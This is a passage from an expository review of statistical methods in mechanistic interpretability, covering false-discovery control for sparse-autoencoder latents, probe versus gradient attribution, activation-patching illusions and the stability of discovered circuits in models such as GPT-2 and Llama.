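$$\frac{\text{false finds}}{R} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i\ \text{null}} e_i,$$

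where the sum covers every candidate whose null hypothesis is true. Each of these e-values has an average of at most 1, and there are at most $K$ of them, so the average of the right-hand side is at most $\alpha$. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when its terms are correlated, so the proof needs no assumption about dependence.

The protection reduces power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below its target, so the procedure misses real effects it could have reported. Wang and Ramdas likewise expect p-values to be more powerful when the assumptions behind them hold.

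The loss is especially large when e-values are converted from p-values. One standard conversion, $e = \tfrac12 p^{-1/2}$, turns a p-value of $5\times10^{-6}$, which would just pass Bonferroni for 10,000 latents, into an e-value of only 224. For e-BH to select a single latent, that latent would need an e-value of 200,000, which corresponds to a p-value of about $6\times10^{-12}$. Building the e-values directly from the data, as in the ablation example, is better.

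*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses betting to estimate how often a simplified network agrees with the original when both undergo matching interventions. The method bets against every possible value of the agreement rate and rules out the values against which the bets win enough money. The remaining values form an interval that stays valid however often the researcher checks it. For one simplified image classifier, 64 trials were enough to establish at least 90 per cent agreement, compared with 1,141 for a cruder method that also allows repeated checks. When a researcher scans many components, Asiaee recommends a Bonferroni correction for now and names e-BH as the next step.

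### Six latents from e-BH and none from knockoffs

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera applies e-BH to 89 candidate latents in GPT-2 small. The model's task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, here Mary. For each latent, Khera compares the model's behaviour with and without ablation and builds an e-process from the results. With a target false discovery rate of 5 per cent, e-BH selected six latents, five of which already had published interpretations that fit the task. Gaussian knockoffs selected none on the same data.

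The knockoff+ formula offers a simpler explanation than e-BH being more powerful. The numerator is at least 1, so the rule either selects nothing or selects at least $1/q$ latents. That minimum is 20 for a target of 5 per cent and 10 for a target of 10 per cent. If only six of the 89 latents matter and the target was 5 per cent, knockoff+ would almost certainly select none, however strong those six were and however good the copies.

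Sentiment is a much easier case for knockoffs. Many latents can add a little information about whether a review is favourable, and Enkhbayar's target of 10 per cent required only ten selections. The method could therefore have been working normally both when it selected 129 latents and when it selected none.

Correlated latents can also make the copies useless. Enkhbayar's construction uses a single number $s$ to set how much every copy differs from its original. For latents scaled to have a variance of 1, each copy has a correlation of $1-s$ with its original. If even one pair of latents has a correlation of 0.99, $s$ can be at most 0.02, so every copy in the set has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. The classifier then has little basis for preferring one to the other.

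Khera tests whether removing a latent damages the model's performance, while Enkhbayar uses knockoffs to test whether the latent adds information about a label. A latent could pass either test and fail the other. Khera's guarantee is easier to trust because e-BH needs only a valid e-value for each latent, whereas knockoffs need a good model of how all the latents vary together.

On artificial data where the relevant latents were known, Khera's procedure made no false selections in ten runs. It found latents with larger causal effects more often, so it probably misses weak ones, and the six latents it found in GPT-2 may not be the only ones that matter.

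### When the search has no fixed size

Most of these procedures require the researcher to know how many candidates there are, which is difficult when an AI agent invents new hypotheses as it goes. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies this problem with agents that look for patterns in a model's outputs, not for latents. For example, an agent might hypothesize that the model writes longer recipes for a certain dish in French than in English.

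Madras and colleagues tried several existing methods in which an agent judges for itself whether it has found a pattern, then tested each reported pattern on 100 fresh queries. The estimated false discovery rate ranged from 40 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, depending on the method. Using half the queries for separate tests and applying e-BH lowered the rate to around the 10 per cent target, but also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36 per cent on average. On some tasks the rate stayed above the target, possibly because the agents' hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

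Part of the loss comes from having to fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If the researcher allows for 1,000 and the agent tests only 200, every e-value has to be five times larger than necessary. Using the actual number isn't automatically safe, because the agent may have used the results to decide when to stop.

The paper's own method, DISCO, limits how much the agent can learn from the results. In its basic form, the agent sees only a rough category for each e-value and must stop testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches a set limit (50 in these experiments). DISCO can then use the number of hypotheses actually tested, after correcting for the information that the categories reveal. It found more true patterns than the other methods with the same guarantee. In exchange, the guarantee had on average about a 3 per cent chance of failing.

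Similar tools for studying the inside of neural networks are still at an early stage. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, lists multiple-testing methods for circuits among the tools statisticians could still develop.

### How the price of a search grows

In the search for integer relations, each tenfold increase in the number of candidates requires one more digit of agreement. The Bonferroni correction works the same way, since testing ten times as many latents requires a p-value ten times smaller. E-values are an even closer parallel, because if none of $K$ candidates is real, the expected number of e-values above $10^d$ is at most $K/10^d$. An e-value of a million is therefore equivalent to six digits of agreement, four of which are needed to offset a search through 10,000 latents. This bound is a theorem for e-values, while the count for integer relations relies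 on treating the sums as random numbers.

The amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the size of the search. To keep 80 per cent power under a Bonferroni correction, a search through 10,000 latents needs 3.7 times as many texts as a test of one latent, and a search through 10 million needs 5.7 times as many. In the ablation example, each further digit takes about 28 prompts.

Benjamini–Hochberg and e-BH also require less evidence for each find as the number of finds grows, which the rule for integer relations does not. With 100 finds among 10,000 latents, each needs only as much evidence as a single find among 100. This is reasonable if the aim is to keep the false share of the list low. But a latent can make the list only because the evidence for others is strong, so someone who picks out one latent to write about should hold it to the stricter standard for a single find among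 all 10,000.

All these calculations depend on counting every candidate the search considered. With 89 candidates and six discoveries, e-BH requires e-values of at least 297. If researchers had chosen the 89 from 10,000 latents because they looked promising on the same prompts, the required e-value would be about 33,000.

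## Does the network use a feature that passes the statistical tests?

Most of these procedures test whether a latent is associated with a label, although Khera's e-values come from ablation. To find out whether a latent influences the model's output, researchers have to change the latent or calculate what a change would do.

Guo and colleagues did both for latents that had already passed a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. They measure influence by what they call intervention attribution. Let $H$ be the model's activations on a prompt, $F(H)$ the log-probability it gives to the right answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the change an experimenter makes to the activations. The attribution of that change is

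$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\right],$$

averaged over prompts. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how fast the output changes with each activation. If the output rises by 0.2 for each unit of some activation, and the edit raises that activation by half a unit, the contribution is 0.1. The attribution is thus the effect the edit would have if the output responded in a straight line. One backward pass, the calculation that also drives training, gives the gradient for a prompt.

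### The same data from two different networks

Suppose a latent for praise has strength $a$, a latent for exclamation marks has strength $b$, and the two are equal on every review tested. One network computes its preference for "great" as $F = a$ and another as $F = b$. Both produce the same outputs on these reviews, so every correlation, p-value and probe result is the same for both. But if an experimenter raises $a$ by 1 without changing $b$, the first network's output rises by 1 and the second's does not change.

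There are infinitely many other possibilities. For any number $t$, the network

$$F = b + t(a-b)$$

also fits the data perfectly, and raising $a$ by 1 changes its output by $t$. The reviews are therefore compatible with an effect of any size in either direction.

Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if an edit moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which the observed prompts don't vary, no statistic based on the observed activations and outputs can determine the edit's effect without further assumptions about how the output responds. Edits in their experiments normally did this. They compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, and no group had more than eleven prompts. The activations for eleven prompts vary in at most ten dimensions, and more than 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. More prompts would cover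 more dimensions, but anyone who has the network's weights can compute the gradient instead.

### Three errors in a probe's prediction

A researcher can use a correlation to predict how an edit changes the output by fitting a straight line to the output as a function of the latent's score, then multiplying the slope by the size of the edit. Guo and colleagues show that the gap between this prediction and the attribution is exactly the sum of three terms. Each term has a simple example, in which $x$ is an activation.

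| Term | Cause | Example | Probe's prediction | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The output follows a curve | $x$ is −1 or 1, the output is $x^3$, the edit adds 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Omitted-variable term | Something that varies with the latent drives the output | $a = b$, the output is $b$, the edit adds 1 to $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | The edit is larger where the model is more sensitive | $x$ is 0 or 2, the output is $x^2/4$, the edit sets $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

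The last example also shows a weakness of attribution. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves the output unchanged in half the cases and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The true average change is −0.5, so the probe is right and the attribution is twice as large as it should be. A gradient gives only the slope at the starting point, and comparing it with real interventions shows whether that is good enough.

### How large is the gap?

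The experiments covered GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE on one layer, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For latents that had passed the statistical correction, the probe's slope was typically 22 to 36 times the attribution. Guo and colleagues also picked latents for their large slopes, which were typically 130 to 400 times the effect of steering the model by a small amount. The attribution matched that effect almost exactly and had the right sign in all 380 cases.

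Some of this gap could be noise, since a slope estimated from few prompts can easily be too large. To check, they simulated slopes that differed from the attribution only by chance. Typical ratios were 4 to 15 for the latents that had passed the correction, and none of 20,000 simulations reached the observed ratio for any model. The evidence about individual latents is weaker, since the gap was significant for only 227 of 756.

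The gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a single latent would make the answer more or less likely in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe. The probe did worse than chance because it uses only the last token of the prompt, where many latents are never active. It predicts no change for those latents, which counts as a miss. Probes that average over all the tokens mostly avoid this problem, but their predictions were still typically 3 to 18 times the attribution and differed from it in sign in 16 to 54 per cent of cases.

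The difference matters to someone choosing which latent to steer. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues looked for the candidate latent with the largest steering response at a step equal to its maximum activation. Attribution ranked that latent first in 16 combinations. The statistic used to select the candidates ranked it first in three, about as many as a random choice would. Attribution had an advantage because it used the same prompts as the steering test. On new prompts, in all 28 combinations, ablating sets of latents chosen by attribution had a larger effect than ablating sets chosen by correlation. It also had a larger effect than ablating sets chosen by the original selection procedure in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was too uncertain to rule out a tie.

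Guo and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma-2-9B completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked of 39 selected latents raises this to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd changes the activations a quarter as much but raises the probability to 0.403. The gradient predicts both changes closely. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, using a rule that required attribution to perform better, and only one combination of model and task qualified. On two other prompts from that task, ablating the 23rd latent raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.014 and 0.007.

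### Latents for reasoning

In 2025 several groups looked for latents that represent reasoning by comparing text that reasons step by step with other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of search in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* and then tested whether the latents they found represent reasoning. They ranked latents by how much higher their peak activity was on worked solutions than on ordinary web text, and kept the top 100. The average difference was between 0.68 and 1.04 standard deviations, depending on the model, layer and source of solutions. With 1,000 texts of each kind, even a difference of 0.68 has a p-value below $10^{-45}$, so chance is very unlikely to explain it, as was the case for the false identities that pass every numerical check.

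But worked solutions also contain words such as "wait" and "let" more often than other text. Ma and colleagues explain why an SAE might capture such cues rather than reasoning itself. In the simplest case, where the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, the penalty $\lambda$ reduces every strength by $\lambda/2$ and removes any smaller than that. Suppose the cue "wait" has strength 1 along a single direction. The rest of what distinguishes reasoning also has a total strength of 1, but it varies so much from text to text that it spreads over 400 directions, with about 0.05 in each. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, the cue keeps a strength of 0.85 and the rest keeps at most 0.3 per cent of its squared size. Real SAEs are more complicated, so this calculation only motivates the experiments.

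For each latent, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most in the worked solutions and inserted them into web text. They put three such tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced random words with them. They also tried short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data, this significantly raised the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the latents. These figures use whichever kind of insertion worked best and include effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the 14 combinations for the main models, the activity of between 23 and 66 of the 100 latents rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

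A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then attacked 248 latents that the inserted tokens had barely affected. It guessed what each latent responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- text without reasoning that should activate the latent to more than half its highest level on the original solutions
- paraphrases of those solutions that should keep it below 5 per cent of that level.

It had up to ten rounds per latent. After these rounds, none of the 248 was judged to be a genuine reasoning latent. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

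None of the 248 latents passed, but the test is severe. A latent could follow reasoning well in everyday text and still fail after ten rounds of deliberate search for exceptions. No latent is known to represent reasoning, so we can't check whether a real reasoning latent would pass. Ma and colleagues also point out that the model might spread reasoning over many latents, in which case no single one should pass.

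They finished with a small steering experiment on Gemma-3-12B. They added a latent at twice its maximum activation and measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Latent steered | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these changes as minimal, which is true only of latent 578. Steering with the other two lowered scores a lot. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and steering probably disrupted the model's answers in general. Steering by the same amount in a random direction might do the same. The experiment shows that amplifying these latents did not improve reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the model normally uses them. Ablation would be a better test of that.

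Deliberate counterexamples can also correct the description of a latent. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad, and tested them on sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate the latent. Suppose a latent responds only to praise for acting but is described as "praise in reviews". The description would score well on random web text, which contains little praise of any kind. A sentence that praises the soundtrack would expose the error, because it fits the description but would not activate the latent.

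### When the intervention misleads

Interventions can also produce false finds, most simply when the edit is too large. Guo and colleagues found that attribution usually predicted the effect of steering well up to a latent's maximum activation. At five times that level, the actual response differed from the prediction by more than half for most of the latents that had passed the correction. Steering this strongly produces activations that may never occur on ordinary text, so the model's response is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary text.

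Smaller edits can do this too. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another. Subspace patching replaces only the part along one direction or a few. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can go wrong in a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

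$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The information travels through $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$, and $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose we run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in the value from $x = 5$ along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2 + 1 = 5$, matching the output for $x = 5$. The patch does this without changing $h_3$. It uses the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs to switch on $h_2$, which no real input does.

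Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, on the task of choosing between Mary and John. They trained a direction inside the eighth layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, so that patching it would make the model prefer the wrong name. The patch removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the entire MLP strengthened it by 8 per cent. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside this MLP cannot affect its output. When they removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. Under the same test, the effect of a direction in the main activation vector that passes between layers fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent.

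In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and consider such directions real facts about how the network represents information. They also argue that good directions fail the test. In the three-unit network, $(0,0,1)$ is the accepted direction. Removing its inert part leaves $(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$, and patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

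That result depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a direction using a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length makes the output 5 again. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. But the suspect direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also gives 5 after the same treatment, because only one direction in this small network affects the output. The test therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones here, and we can't tell from this example how well it works in GPT-2.

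Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a consistent shift of nearly half is substantial even if it rarely changes the choice. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction fitted to one pair may only force that answer. Makelov and colleagues should have tested each direction on new pairs.

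The best evidence against the MLP direction comes from a null network. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found directions of this kind. Finding one in the trained MLP is therefore not evidence that training created it.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole. It proves that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit network, $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ has exactly the opposite effect to $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, and the two effects cancel when a real input changes both. In GPT-2's MLP, the rest would have to contribute roughly −55 per cent of the whole effect.

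Training often selects such directions because it rewards larger effects without limit. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction on film reviews like those in the sentiment example, using the last state before the output of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Patching this direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole state, which has the same effect as swapping the review. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole state.

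## Do discovered circuits survive a second look?

A circuit is a claim about many components, so a search for one covers far more candidates than a search for a latent or a direction. Researchers treat the network as a graph. The nodes are its MLPs and its attention heads, which move information from one token to another. An edge joins two nodes if the first node's output is part of the second's input. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Any subset of these edges could be a circuit, so there are $2^{32{,}491}$, or about $10^{9{,}781}$, candidates. About $10^{789}$ of them have exactly 325 edges, which is one per cent of the edges in the network.

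No computer can try them all, so automated methods judge one edge at a time. Take the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which GPT-2 should complete with a number above 73. The experimenter corrupts the prompt by replacing 1973 with 1901, so that almost any two-digit number is a correct completion. They then replace one edge's signal in the original run with its signal from the corrupted run and measure how much the output changes.

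ACDC, which Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, goes through the edges one at a time and removes each one whose replacement changes the output by less than a set threshold. Measuring every edge's effect exactly on 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs of GPT-2 small. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, instead estimates all the effects from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt. It averages each edge's estimates over the prompts and keeps the edges with the largest averages. EAP-IG refines this method by averaging the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the original input.

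There are far more candidate circuits than the data can distinguish. If a researcher records only whether a circuit agrees with the full model on each of 1,000 prompts, there are $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, possible patterns of agreement. Since there are $10^{789}$ circuits of 325 edges, at least about $10^{488}$ of them must share the same pattern, though circuits with that pattern may not agree with the model on many prompts.

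### Running the search again

Recomputing constants with more digits tends to change the weights of an accidental relation, while those of a true one stay the same. The nearest equivalent for a circuit is to repeat the search with new prompts, wording or settings and check whether the same edges appear again.

Méloux and colleagues did this with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's newer Llama-3.2-1B. They used the task with years, the choice between Mary and John, and subject–verb agreement. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. Two random circuits, each containing 1% of the edges, would have an index of about 0.005.

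They varied the data by bootstrap resampling, by generating new prompts and by paraphrasing existing ones. Bootstrap resampling draws prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is the same size. The average overlap was 0.56 for resampling, 0.79 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. These averages cover different tasks, because they did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. The next table averages only the five model-task combinations tested with all three methods.

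| Change to the data | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.43 | 38% |
| New prompts | 0.75 | 16% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Bootstrap samples give the least stable circuits, although GPT-2's circuit for agreement was the same in every bootstrap sample. The overall result is odd because, in theory, bootstrap samples vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size. The gap probably comes from some other difference between the datasets. The circuits also differ in quality. On the Mary-and-John task, bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B disagreed with the model on 66 per cent of prompts, compared with 15 per cent for circuits from new prompts. A circuit that disagrees with the model on most prompts is a poor explanation of it, even if the circuit is stable.

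Circuits are unstable partly because an edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect is often about half the mean, and the standard deviation of EAP's estimate often exceeds the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent, which is enough to reorder edges near the cut-off.

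Changing the settings can matter more. For one version of Llama on the task with years, one group of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave a circuit of 10, with only three edges in common. Each circuit gave a different answer from the model on about a fifth of the prompts, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either.

Yet the choice of edges is far from random. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for GPT-2 small on this task, the 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. Seven edges appeared in more than 80 per cent of the circuits, while half of the 464 appeared in fewer than 10 per cent. The Jaccard index counts all edges equally, so circuits that share the most common edges can still have a low overlap if their other edges differ.

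### Sampling noise and wording

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates variation between samples of prompts, between wordings and between individual prompts.

They trace part of the variation between samples to the way EAP-IG scores an edge. Suppose the input moves in $K$ equal steps from the corrupted prompt to the original, and an activation on the edge takes the values $a_0, \dots, a_K$. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the output with respect to that activation at step $k$. EAP-IG and their own method, CEAP, compute

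$$\text{EAP-IG} = \frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k).$$

EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, even steps where the activation hardly moves. CEAP weights each step's gradient by how far the activation moves.

This can change the ranking of edges. Suppose the input changes in many small steps as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. One edge carries $t^2$ and contributes its square, $t^4$, to the output. Another carries $t$ and contributes $0.8t$. Over the whole path they add 1 and 0.8, which are also their CEAP scores. EAP-IG scores the first edge 2/3 and the second 0.8, so it ranks the less important edge higher. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches like these.

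CEAP was tested by running a separate search on each of four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000. Its circuits overlapped across the sets about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well.

Even with better scoring, the circuits found still depend on how the prompts are worded. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts from the agreement task. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between the groups. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express the task in any number of templates. Training models with very few non-zero weights didn't clearly help, because it increased the overlap between different tasks as well as between templates.

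This may not contradict the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task. They also averaged scores over many prompts before choosing edges, which can hide differences between templates.

The variation between individual prompts is mostly harmless. Wu and colleagues measure a circuit's unfaithfulness as $|1 - Q'/Q|$, where $Q$ is the change in the model's preference between the corrupted and the original prompt, and $Q'$ is the same change for the circuit. A difference of 0.2 between $Q$ and $Q'$ gives an unfaithfulness of 0.25 when $Q$ is 0.8 and $Q'$ is 0.6, but 20 when $Q$ is 0.01 and $Q'$ is 0.21. The extreme values in their experiments came mainly from prompts where the corruption barely changed the model's preference.

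### Different edges, same computation?

Two circuits with different edges may still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model sees a sequence of random words, then the sequence's opening words again, and has to supply the next word. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. Three ACDC searches for each of these five conditions on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

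In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. This difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Across the five models, the difference ranged from 0.5 to 1.6 times the standard deviation of the overlap between repeat searches.

The edges that ACDC selected for only one band were not specialized for that band. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges shared by all five conditions, the gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the edges' own band, depending on the model. In the four larger models, the edges common to most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

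One result seems to conflict with this. In the largest model, circuits found on prompts with rare words were right on 92 per cent of prompts with common words, while circuits found on prompts with common words were right on 72 per cent of prompts with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. On an agreement task, where the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models.

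The tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that six networks used different components for the two tasks, and in these six the searches found circuits that differed in both function and edges.

Wu and colleagues treat different edges as a sign of different algorithms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues first want each circuit tested on the other conditions. One study varied word frequency, which leaves the structure of the prompt unchanged. The other varied the template, which changes that structure, and found much larger differences. Wu and colleagues describe a circuit that was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones when applied to a different prompt. Testing every template's circuit on every other template would be a better test.

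Whether a circuit passes a test also depends on how strictly the researcher isolates it. A lenient test keeps all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, while a strict test keeps only the chosen edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the lenient test inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In their tests, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of the larger models, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for ACDC. Some of the instability of EAP-IG circuits may therefore come from circuits that were too small to work, but the edges of ACDC's working circuits varied too.

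### Tests on published circuits

Researchers can also test a circuit without repeating the search. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit should score higher than the full model about as often as the model scores higher than the circuit.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
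- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge that the experimenter has added at random.

The tests covered six circuits. Two belong to networks compiled from known programs, so their correct circuits are known. The induction circuit continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit predicts variable names in code documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
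|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John | fail | fail | fail |
| Years | fail | fail | fail |

A failure on equivalence is not necessarily serious. The test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail. A pass on equivalence or independence can also be weak evidence, because these tests are less likely to detect a significant problem when there are few prompts. Failures on minimality are easier to interpret. About half the edges in the circuit for years could be removed without making it less faithful to the model, as could about a fifth of those in the circuit for Mary and John.

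Shi and colleagues also compared the four discovered circuits with random ones, which serve as the null network here. The circuits for years and for Mary and John reproduced the model's behaviour better than most random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. This is easier than it sounds, because if a task needs 50 particular edges, a random 90 per cent of the edges will include all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. Beating such circuits shows that a search did better than chance, but not that every edge it chose belongs in the circuit.

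### What a certificate covers

In *Certified Circuits* (2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues run a circuit search 1,000 times, each time after deleting each example from the full dataset with probability $p$. Their method works with any circuit search. It certifies an edge as in the circuit if more than a share $\tau$ of the runs select it, and as out if more than a share $\tau$ omit it. It makes no decision about the remaining edges and leaves them out of the circuit. The method allows for the limited number of runs, so its guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.

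The guarantee covers up to $r$ edits to the dataset, each of which adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

A run deletes all $r$ of the edited examples with probability $p^r$, in which case the edits have no effect. So $r$ edits can change the share of runs that select an edge by at most $1-p^r$. For image networks, Anani and colleagues use $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives $r = 1$. One edit can reduce a share of 0.95 to no lower than 0.55, so most runs would still select the edge.

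They make the stronger claim that the method would certify the edge again on the edited dataset, but this does not follow. Suppose a search always selects an edge unless one particular example is present. Without that example, the share of runs that select the edge is 1. Adding the example lowers the share to 0.6, because 40 per cent of runs keep it, and the method would make no decision about the edge. The certificate does rule out a switch from certified in to certified out.

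With larger datasets, $r$ reached 59. At $\tau = 0.95$, that requires each run to delete 99 per cent of the examples.

A certified circuit is stable but may still be wrong. An algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the same edges would be certified for any number of edits to the dataset. The guarantee also does not cover different settings, or a rewording of the whole dataset, which would count as one edit per prompt.

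On three tasks with GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges. The results for images are harder to interpret. On one set of difficult photographs, certified circuits averaged 94 per cent accuracy, uncertified ones 60 per cent and the full network 7 per cent. But each circuit was for a single class and was tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that always predicted its own class would score 100 per cent.

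### Explanations that fit equally well

A search that returns the same circuit every time can still miss an equally good one, because the algorithm may always break ties the same way. In their study of overlap, Méloux and colleagues therefore distinguish instability, which more data might reduce, from non-identifiability, where no amount of data can single out one explanation.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for non-identifiability in networks small enough for them to list every circuit. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It contains 85 circuits that compute this function perfectly. Each circuit's neurons can be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average, which gives 45,543 explanations in total.

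One neuron can have several interpretations, depending on the cut-off above which it counts as active. In another of their networks, one neuron is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when only one input is 1, and least active when both are 1. It detects "neither input is 1" if the cut-off is between the first two levels, and "the inputs are not both 1" if it is between the last two. Either interpretation can be part of a correct formula for "exclusive or".

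The total overstates the disagreement, because some explanations differ only in cases that never arise. Suppose one neuron computes "not both" and another computes "neither" from the same two inputs. The second can't be 1 while the first is 0, so a neuron that reads from them could be described as computing either "first or second" or simply "first". Méloux and colleagues count these as separate explanations. An experimenter could tell them apart by forcing the first neuron to 0 and the second to 1.

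As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of this kind rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Selecting for the smallest circuit did not leave a unique one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

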